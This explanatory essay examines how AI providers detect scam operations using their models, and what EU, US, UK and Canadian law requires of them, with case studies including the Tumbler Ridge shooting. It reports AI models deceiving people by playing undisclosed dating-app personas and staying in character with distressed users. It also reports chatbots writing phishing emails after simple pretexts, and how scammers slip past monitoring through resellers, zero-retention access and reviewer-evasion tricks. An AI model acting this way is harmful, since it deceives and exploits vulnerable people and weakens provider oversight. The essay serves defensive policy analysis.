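
Scanning on the user's device keeps innocent prompts away from the provider. But when a scammer uses an AI model, the device belongs to the scammer, who can switch off the scanner or send requests from software that doesn't include it. Scanning works better on the victim's phone, because the victim has a reason to leave the scanner on.

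Matching against known material means software alerts staff only when a prompt contains something already on a list, such as the address of a fake trading app or a wallet that has received stolen cryptocurrency. It exposes very little about other users, and it would catch a scammer who pasted the link to SecuG Pro. It cannot recognise a new message written by the model, and a careful scammer can add the link afterwards.

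Aggregate analysis looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system drops groups that are too small, so staff see themes and their size without seeing individual conversations. Anthropic said Clio had revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

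A scam centre running hundreds of accounts from the same script might show up in the same way. A lone scammer would not, because a minimum group size that protects individual privacy would also hide his fraud. His requests would most likely be grouped with those of many innocent people writing about the stock market. A provider could investigate a suspicious group by going back to the accounts behind it, which would be a far narrower search than reading everything but would still require someone to read individual conversations.

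## What can an AI provider see of a scam, and what do providers do?

An AI provider normally sees the text that a scammer asks for and some details of the scammer's account. It doesn't see who receives the text or what happens to their money. Providers have still closed accounts behind scams that reached hundreds or thousands of people, sometimes after a tip from another company. Much of what providers know about these operations comes from scammers who also used the model for office work.

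### One scam seen by four companies

Suppose a scammer in Cambodia pays $30 a month for a writing assistant that a small software company sells to sales teams. The company is a deployer, meaning it passes each request through an API to a frontier model and shows the user the reply. The scammer's target is a widow in Leeds who clicked on a Facebook advertisement for investment tips and joined a WhatsApp chat. The example is invented, but its steps follow cases that OpenAI has published.

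Over six weeks the scammer asks for about 200 pieces of text, including cheerful summaries of the day's share prices in British English. When the widow mentions her late husband, he pastes in her message and asks for a kind reply. He translates her questions into Chinese for his supervisor and the supervisor's answers into English. The widow sends £40,000 in all.

| Stage | AI provider | Deployer | Social network | Her bank |
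|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: advertisement | A request for advertising copy | The same request, plus the user's email address and card | The advertiser's account, the advertisement and who clicked | Nothing |
| Days 2–20: friendly chat | Market summaries, kind replies, translations | The same text, all from one user | Who writes to whom and how often, and any complaints | Nothing |
| Day 21: first payment | Instructions for opening a trading account | The same text | More messages | £2,000 to a new payee |
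| Days 22–41: larger payments | Encouraging messages | The same text | More messages | £33,000 in several transfers |
| Day 42: refused withdrawal | A polite note about a release fee | The same text | Perhaps a complaint | £5,000 |

An honest financial adviser could have sent almost any of these requests. The note about a fee is the most suspicious, but real firms charge fees too. The provider can't tell whether the scammer sent the text as written, edited it first or never used it.

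The provider may not know that the 200 requests came from one person, because they all arrive through the deployer's account, mixed with requests from the deployer's other customers. OpenAI and Anthropic let deployers attach an anonymous code for each end user, which would link the requests without naming anyone. The deployer can link them more easily, and it knows the user's card, country and working hours. But a small software company probably has nobody whose job is to look for fraud.

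### The dating apps that looked like role-play

The best evidence that a scam can look harmless to the provider is a case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas on the apps, which had talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote about 2.36 million messages for these personas, an average of at most 94 per person contacted.

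Users paid for messages and matches with in-app coins. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. The rest belonged to gig workers whom the studio paid to make live video calls and follow users on social media, so that anyone with doubts would meet a real person. The studio instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to avoid requests for photos or calls. Its software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

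Anthropic had the conversations themselves, but says that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. The instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, whose users know they are talking to software. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character.

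A provider could have learned more by looking outside the text. Anthropic's usage policy requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, so an instruction never to disclose this is a reason to download the app and check what it tells users. Even that might not have been enough here, because the studio had built the apps to deceive reviewers. Part of the software switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app, and the studio could hide its outside payment pages then.

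In this case the deployer was the criminal, unlike the software company in the Leeds example. Anthropic (2025) described another criminal deployer, whose Telegram bot wrote romance-scam messages for other scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users. A deployer like that won't report its own customers, so the provider has to find the operation itself.

### Do AI models help scammers who ask?

Scam centres use AI tools. Interpol officials said in February 2026 that cheap AI tools were helping South-East Asian scam centres reach more victims despite government crackdowns (*AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims*, The Star, 2026). *ChatGPT was used 'to help scammers do their thing'* (Reuters, 2025) describes Duncan Okindo, who expected a customer service job in Thailand but spent four months in a compound on the Myanmar-Thai border, where scammers used ChatGPT. An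 investigation published in *Four days to make victims fall in love* (CNA, 2026) found that American technology powers much of the scam industry.

A provider's earliest chance to stop a scam is for the model to refuse to help. Reuters tested this in September 2025 with Fred Heiding, a Harvard phishing researcher, by asking six leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, for phishing emails aimed at older people. Some refused at first but usually complied after a simple excuse, such as the user claiming to be an academic or a novelist. Reuters then tested nine of the emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link.

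That is about a dozen people, too few to rank the chatbots, and the test had no emails by human scammers for comparison. In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent personalised emails to 101 people. Emails that AI wrote without human help got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same share as emails by human experts, while generic spam got 12%. But clicking a link is only an early step towards sending money, and most investment scams depend on weeks of conversation.

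*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) reports an experiment on romance scams in which participants chatted for a week without knowing whether a person or a language model was writing to them. The model earned more of their trust, and 46% did what it asked, against 18% for the human operators. Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-scam conversations through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. Participants in a study risk much less than real victims do, so the 46% is weak evidence of how many people would hand over their savings. The filter result is more directly useful because it agrees with what Anthropic found in the dating apps.

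Some products help even scammers who disguise nothing. When Jeff Horwitz placed fake investment advertisements for Reuters, for example, Meta's advertising tool suggested wording about a "proven system". The advertisements promised 10% a week, which no honest investment does, so the deception was visible in the request and Meta could have trained the tool to refuse it.

The scammer in the Leeds example asks for nothing that a model should refuse. Most scams OpenAI has found look similar. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scammers who mainly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce website content, and who fitted it into methods they already had. Better refusals would stop people who openly ask for a phishing email, but would do little about a request to translate a question about share prices.

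OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. This is encouraging if correct, but OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises. The ratio also doesn't show whether ChatGPT prevents more losses than it helps to cause, because one scammer's message can go to thousands of people.

### How providers look for misuse

All the large providers forbid fraud in their usage policies, and they rely mostly on software to find breaches. Anthropic (2025) describes classifiers, programs that check what users type and check the model's replies before or after delivery. A classifier can block a reply or flag an account for further attention, but banning accounts on a single flag would mostly affect innocent people.

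Besides Clio, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each conversation and then summarises the summaries. This would suit the Leeds case well. No single request reveals the scam, but a summary might read "translates from Chinese for a supervisor, consoles a widow and urges her to invest", and a reviewer would want to see more. The method works only if the provider can link the requests to one user and still has the text of those requests.

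Human investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same operation. Once they are satisfied, the company bans the whole group and usually tries to stop the owners from coming back. OpenAI did this to the Cambodian network it described in July 2026. It has found that scam centres typically respond to a ban by starting again with some details changed. Some have told ChatGPT to remove em dashes from their messages, apparently because readers see them as a sign of AI.

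Providers ask some customers for identification, but rarely because of scams. Anthropic can require an account's owner to prove their identity after signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans the account if they fail. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. Anthropic thinks the riskiest biology work is safe only in "trusted user programs", in which a provider first checks who the researchers are. Such checks make sense when the danger comes from the model's skill. A scammer needs only fluent English and patience, which every model on the market offers, so a provider would have to check every customer to catch scammers this way.

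The companies also share what they find. After banning the dating-app studio, Anthropic published its web domains and the names of its app packages, gave Apple and Google the identities behind the store listings, and told the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. A social network can use a list like this to find accounts that the AI provider cannot see.

### Who found the scams

The threat reports of Anthropic and OpenAI describe individual operations, and some of them mention what started the investigation.

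| Case | What the model did | Reported scale | How the company came across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake review jobs (OpenAI, February 2025) | Translated chat between Urdu and English | A cluster of accounts | Tip from Meta |
| Fake investment groups (OpenAI, October 2025) | Wrote text messages and whole group chats | Bulk texts to US numbers | An OpenAI investigator received one of the texts |
| "Date Bait" (OpenAI, February 2026) | Wrote advertisements and ran a chatbot | Likely hundreds of victims a month | Not stated |
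| "False Witness" (OpenAI, February 2026) | Posed as lawyers and translated | At least six fake law firms | Not stated |
| Cambodian network (OpenAI, July 2026) | Wrote, translated and forged documents | Possibly hundreds of targets | Lead from WhatsApp |
| Dating apps (Anthropic, September 2026) | Played the personas | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | Not stated |

Meta or its subsidiary WhatsApp supplied the lead in two of the six cases, which OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describe. This makes sense because a victim can report a chat to WhatsApp but rarely knows which model wrote the messages.

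No report credits a classifier with finding any of the six. Classifiers may still find many scammers, because a company has little reason to write about a routine ban, and Anthropic says it chose its cases for being notable and new. In the dating-app case, most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through its general checks for account abuse. If that happened here, Anthropic found the studio because of how the studio obtained access, not because of what the personas wrote.

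OpenAI's cases are detailed because the scammers used ChatGPT for their office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the Date Bait network advertised an escort service on social media to young Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where a "mentor" persuaded them to pay for a series of "tasks". The network used both ChatGPT accounts and the API. One user asked for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". The network also asked ChatGPT to write daily reports listing each victim with a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take at the end.

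A provider can learn about losses, but only from what the scammers choose to type. OpenAI says the Date Bait scammers appeared to be taking thousands of dollars a day, but that it couldn't verify this. The False Witness network targeted people who had already lost money to fraud, offering to recover it for an advance fee. The FBI had issued a public warning about that scheme, which gave OpenAI some outside confirmation.

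The July 2026 case shows that a chat provider can see much more than the fraud itself. Users in the Cambodian network translated messages between staff, kept records of workers' debts and fines, and discussed what appeared to be escape attempts. OpenAI couldn't establish what had happened to any particular worker, but some of the people typing the messages may have been prisoners. Banning the account stops their employer from using it but doesn't free them.

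A careful scammer who used the model only to write and translate would leave far fewer clues, so the published cases probably overstate how easy scammers are to recognise. None of these reports estimates how many scams the company missed or how many honest customers it banned.

Google's reports concentrate on hacking. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on the group's own research, activity in Google's AI model Gemini, and the work of Mandiant, Google's subsidiary that helps companies after break-ins. Investigators who start from a break-in have evidence from the victim, which an AI provider normally lacks. The group published further reports in September and on 16 November 2026.

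Google's largest known scam case is a lawsuit it filed in June 2026 against a China-based group it calls Outsider Enterprise, which it accuses of using Gemini to produce fake websites and messages on a large scale. According to OECD's *Google Sues Chinese Cybercrime Group for Using Gemini AI in Large-Scale Scams* (2026), an AI-generated summary, the group had hundreds of thousands of victims, mostly in the United States. A request to build a fake login page can look like ordinary web development, because the page is designed to resemble the real one. But the finished page has to be put online, where Google can look for it without reading any prompts.

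### How long the evidence lasts

Most of these methods need stored text. In 2025 OpenAI kept text from its API for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse. Google kept text from the Gemini API for 55 days, and Anthropic cut its retention period from 30 days to seven. Anthropic can keep text for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as breaking its rules. OpenAI normally keeps ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, which is another reason investigators learn more from ChatGPT than from the API.

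The widow in Leeds makes her last payment on day 42. Suppose she realises on day 50 that the money is gone and reports the chat to WhatsApp, which passes the lead to the AI provider on day 60. A provider that keeps text for 30 days would have the requests from day 30 onwards, including the note about the fee. One that keeps text for 55 days would have nearly everything. One that keeps it for seven days would have only what a classifier had flagged at the time. It would then have to ask the deployer, which may have kept its own copies and can say whose card paid for the account.

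Some business customers negotiate a zero-retention contract, under which the provider processes the text without storing it afterwards. Hospitals, law firms and banks have good reasons to want this, since the text can contain other people's secrets. Classifiers can still check a request while the model is answering it, and Anthropic keeps the classifier's result even under such a contract. But the provider can't later summarise an account's last 200 requests or search for a message that a victim has reported.

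In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of biologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform had used a zero-retention service to hide what the biologists were writing. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention. A scam centre could buy access in the same way.

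Keeping all text for longer would help investigators, but nearly all of the extra text would come from innocent people, and it could be stolen or obtained by court order. A provider could keep less by storing summaries or classifier scores for each user, though scores help little if the classifier missed the scam.

### Resold access and open models

Providers can only close accounts that they can connect to a user, and a growing trade in resold accounts makes that difficult. Resellers open accounts in bulk with false identities or stolen cards and sell access to people the provider would refuse. Anthropic found one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The dating-app studio got its access from Chinese resellers and switched between accounts.

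A reseller's account looks to a provider like one very busy customer with strange and varied interests. The provider can't sort the account's requests by person unless the reseller cooperates, so summarising the account's activity stops working. Banning the account is easy to justify because resale breaks the rules, but the scammers using it lose access only until the reseller opens another.

Other criminals steal access from honest companies. Anthropic reports that hackers it linked to a group called ShinyHunters used one stolen API key, the password that lets software use a model, for about three weeks, during which their requests arrived under the name of a legitimate business. Security Affairs' *Google* describes a black market in keys that thieves take from poorly protected AI software. It also mentions Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private AI model for crime. Xanthorox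 actually ran on commercial and open-source tools, so its buyers still relied partly on companies that could cut them off.

Sometimes even the user doesn't know which company's model is answering. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and shown them the replies as its own. A scammer who thought he was using Moonshot's model could have been getting his messages from Claude, and Anthropic would have had no account of his to close.

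Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that hacking attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Scammers need frontier models even less than hackers do, because open-weight models that run on an ordinary computer can easily handle translation and short friendly messages, the most common uses in OpenAI's cases. When a scammer runs a model this way, there is no account to ban.

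Scam centres still use ChatGPT and Claude, probably because they are convenient, and after a ban they need little more than a new account. In one case, a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. According to OpenAI's report, such operations also used Chinese models that they ran themselves.

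## What does the law require of AI providers about misuse?

AI providers mostly look for scammers voluntarily. The laws written for the most capable models address disasters far larger than a scam, and the platform laws that now cover some chatbots mainly protect the chatbots' users, not the strangers those users might write to. The strongest pressure on providers to report their customers followed a mass shooting in Canada. The Canadian government's bill lists seven kinds of harmful content, which do not include fraud.

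### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, these providers have had to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

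Article 55, which contains these duties, does not mention monitoring customers. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to doing so. The code is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the Act, much as British platforms can use Ofcom's codes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

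Signatories to the chapter promise to keep gathering evidence about a model after release. They might analyse logs in ways that protect privacy, collect information about breaches of their usage rules, or search public forums for signs of misuse. To reduce a risk, they might filter user inputs and model answers, or let only vetted customers use some functions. In practice, this is a duty to monitor misuse, but only for systemic risks.

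The code names four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation covers deception and personalised targeting, particularly over many messages with people who don't realise what is happening, as in a romance scam. But it has to target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the scammer who wrote to the widow in Leeds did neither. The dating apps that Anthropic found, which reached 25,000 people in two weeks, might qualify. Signatories must also consider other risks, including risks to economic security, so a provider could decide that fraud on an industrial scale counts, or that it doesn't.

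The rules on reporting incidents are also unclear. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property", and the code gives signatories 15 days to report such harm. If losing one's savings counts as harm to property, a provider might have to report individual scams. I doubt lawmakers intended this, since such reports would overwhelm the AI Office and a provider would seldom know about the loss.

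Two other parts of the Act apply more directly to scams, but they bind the people who run the scams. Article 5 bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause them significant harm. Article 50 requires companies that offer chatbots to design them so that people know they are talking to a machine. Both would apply to the dating-app studio if it offered its apps in the EU. Criminals who ignore fraud law are unlikely to obey either article.

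### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version of March 2026 closely follows California's law.

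| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of customers | Expected by the code, for systemic risks | Not required | Not required |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

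Both state laws require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", but neither requires them to monitor customers. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A company that promises monitoring in its framework could therefore face a penalty for breaking that promise, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise little.

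California's definition of catastrophic risk includes "theft by false pretense", the legal term for taking someone's property by lying, but it does not cover ordinary fraud. The model must commit the theft without meaningful human oversight, whereas in nearly all the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, people decided whom to target and what to send. A single incident must also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage or losses. If each victim lost about US$640,000, as the Hong Kong physiotherapist did, one incident would need some 1,560 victims to reach $1 billion.

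New York's additions don't change this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* identifies the shorter reporting deadline as one of the main differences. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, members of the public will also be able to report incidents but can't sue under the Act. The attorney general can sue, and Davis Polk notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

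That department already supervises how banks guard against fraud, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its rulemaking powers under the Act as broad. But it couldn't easily use those powers against scams, because the Act concerns catastrophic harm. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the Act with most state AI laws, which concern matters such as bias and consumer deception.

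One of those other laws, California's SB 243, requires the operator of a companion chatbot to disclose that the chatbot is software if a reasonable person would think it was human. Like the EU's rule, it applies to the app's operator and does not require the company behind the model to check compliance.

### Identifying cloud customers, and the bills in Congress

In January 2024 the Commerce Department made the American proposal closest to the banks' "know your customer" rules. It would require cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers by collecting names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not made the rule final by the end of 2025.

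Even if it took effect, the rule would probably miss most scammers who use AI. It covers services on which customers run software they choose, whereas a customer of a frontier AI API only sends text to somebody else's model. The rule's purpose is also different, since the government wants to know which foreigners are renting powerful computers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, has a similar aim and would extend export controls to foreigners who use advanced chips over the internet.

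Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems for government testing. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a House bill from the same year, would address scams by raising the penalties for people who use AI to commit fraud. The Trump administration wants one federal law in place of differing state laws, so California's and New York's rules may not last in their present form. New York has partly prepared for this by letting its new office accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of its own.

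American regulators have tried once to hold an AI company responsible for deceptive text its customers might publish. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce detailed product reviews from very little information, and ordered it to stop offering that service. Under new leadership, the agency withdrew the order in December 2025, saying it had burdened AI innovation without an adequate legal basis. A case against a tool that writes fake reviews on request is easier to make than one against a general model, so the reversal makes similar cases against the large providers unlikely for now.

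### Chatbots under platform law

Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web, so ChatGPT's search function is subject to duties on illegal content, including fraud. These duties concern content the user might encounter. They apply if a saver asks for a good trading platform and the reply links to a fake one, but not if a scammer asks for a message to send to the saver.

Early in 2026, X's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. Ofcom could investigate X, where users were sharing the images, but said that the Act did not let it investigate their creation on Grok's standalone service. In February the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The government was still asking for views in its December consultation. Extending those duties would help with scams only if the new rules also covered what users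 do to other people.

The EU has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million. The Act can also cover chatbots inside designated platforms, and the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026. Neither route covers businesses that reach a model through an API, unless their own services are platforms or search engines.

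Article 18 of the Digital Services Act also requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled whether a chatbot that stores its users' conversations counts as a hosting service. If it does, AI providers in the EU already have this limited duty to report.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

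O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. Automated software flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold at the time. When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

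Ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa. Solomon said afterwards that the company had offered no substantial new safety protocols, and Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not change, according to Geist. The Logic also reported that the government had reconvened an expert panel on online harms.

In its letter of 26 February, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds its software uses for violence. It also described looser criteria for referring users to the police, which can cover users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date. Under these criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

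According to the letter, OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of this work seems to have started before the shooting. But OpenAI apparently did not apply the new criteria to earlier bans. Solomon later said that OpenAI had agreed to review old cases and report them to the RCMP, Canada's federal police, where appropriate. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

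DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. The same month, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the current procedure. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. A few cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on the hard ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

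The government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible but hard to establish. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had already visited the home over mental health concerns. A call would have added to what the police knew, but nobody can say what they would have done with it.

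A *Mother Jones* investigation in November, which Joveski summarises, alleges that ChatGPT advised the attacker on weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If this is right, the model should have refused, so the failure went beyond reporting.

Outsiders still can't check most of OpenAI's account. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents for an investigation, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

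### What came of Canada's threat

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It would impose safety duties directly on large chatbot services but would not require them to tell the police about a dangerous user. *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a guide by the law firm Osler, explains that providers would have to publish their "criteria and processes, if any," for notifying the police of a risk of death or serious injury, and statistics on the notifications they made. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

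According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP. Providers would not have to search proactively for harmful content.

The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation at once when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. If this had been law in 2025, the attacker might have received a helpline number, but OpenAI would still not have been required to call the police.

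Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and more for offences such as disobeying the regulator's orders. Companies that took due care would have a defence.

Fraud could be covered indirectly, because chatbot services would have to reduce the risk of their software posing as a human or as a licensed professional whose advice people might rely on. An AI "investment expert" does both. But the duty would apply only to public chatbot services that are large enough or that the government has designated. A provider that sold the underlying model through an API would probably not be covered.

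British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

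Parliament has paid more attention to other parts of the bill. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, describes an October debate about the ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the many questions left to later regulations. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the bill was still in committee on 5 December, amendments were due in the new year, and the government, which has a majority, would probably decide which ones succeed.

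### Should providers have to report dangerous users?

The case for a legal duty begins with the provider's position, since it may be the only one who knows about the misuse. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a reviewer had read the conversations, and whether the police were told depended on a threshold OpenAI had set for itself. Eight months later, the company was using a different threshold. Supporters of a legal duty can reasonably argue that such decisions should not depend on each company's current policy.

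A case in Florida shows that a report can work. A 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and described waiting for her in a gym car park with a gun. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to local police. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, the first two with an electronic monitor, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). Detectives also had text messages he had sent the woman, which they compared with the chats, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026).

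The same case shows how little a provider can establish from text. The man told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns. A reviewer can't search a house or call a relative, and has to tell a plan from a fantasy, a novel or an outburst of anger. OpenAI's looser criteria will flag more people who plan violence without saying when or how, but also more who only talk about it.

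Over-reporting results from the rarity of real attackers as well as from companies' incentives. Suppose a provider has 500 million users and one in a million is planning a serious attack. If its reviewers identify 80% of those 500 people and wrongly report only one in 100,000 other users, the police receive 400 correct reports and 5,000 mistaken ones. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result.

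A fine for failing to report would make this worse, because companies would seldom be penalized for mistaken reports. American financial firms, which face penalties for not reporting suspicious transactions, filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023. A mistaken report about a bank transfer usually sits in a database, but one about a death threat could send armed officers to someone's home.

An Epoch Times article on the website of a Canadian civil liberties group argues that even the present bill creates bad incentives, because its obligations are unclear and its penalties are high. The argument seems overstated for police reports, which the bill doesn't require, but it is more persuasive about conversations, which an overcautious company could interrupt far too often.

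Medicine has faced the same objection about confidentiality. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff* that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Critics warned that dangerous patients would stop confiding in therapists. The economist Griffin Edwards found in 2014 that homicides rose by about 5% in states that made warnings mandatory. That is one study of a small effect in noisy data, and a chatbot isn't a therapist, but people do confide in chatbots. Huxiu similarly argues that users censor themselves when they fear surveillance. OpenAI already treats suicidal users differently and does not report them to the police.

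Forcing companies to search conversations also raises a constitutional problem. If a law compelled a provider to do so, courts could treat the provider as an agent of the state, and a defendant could challenge the evidence as the product of a warrantless search. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill potentially engages.

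American law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. By contrast, OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter, about two a day (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A duty to report can evidently work on a large scale when reviewers can recognise the material by looking at it, which is rarely possible with threats of violence.

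A duty limited to what a company already knows would have covered Tumbler Ridge, because a human reviewer had read the account. But a company could avoid having to report misuse by not looking for it, and Europe's old hosting rules had the same weakness. Canada's bill doesn't fix this either. Large providers would probably keep looking, because a missed attack brings lawsuits and publicity, but smaller ones might stop.

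Geist wants companies to publish their rules and yearly totals of the reports they make. Under this proposal, the government would write common rules only if the companies' own standards proved too strict. Bill C-34 largely follows this approach. Yearly totals need context to be useful, and Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its 200 referrals. Without knowing how many cases reviewers considered, or how many referrals turned out to be justified, nobody can tell whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

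Nearly all of this argument is about violence, and the existing rules on disclosure fit fraud badly. The American Stored Communications Act lets companies volunteer a user's messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. That exception doesn't cover a threat to someone's savings. The Act has other exceptions, including one that lets a company protect its own property, and courts haven't settled whether the Act covers chatbots. Still, a provider that wanted to give police the Leeds scammer's conversations would have a less certain legal basis than OpenAI had in Florida. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies only to threats to life or safety.

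## Which platform duties carry over to frontier AI APIs?

Existing rules on AI misuse mostly concern threats to life, so a government that wanted AI providers to act against scams would have to write new duties. The duties it already imposes on platforms are the obvious template. Some would need little change. Others depend on strangers seeing scams and reporting them, which happens constantly on Facebook but rarely with text from an API.

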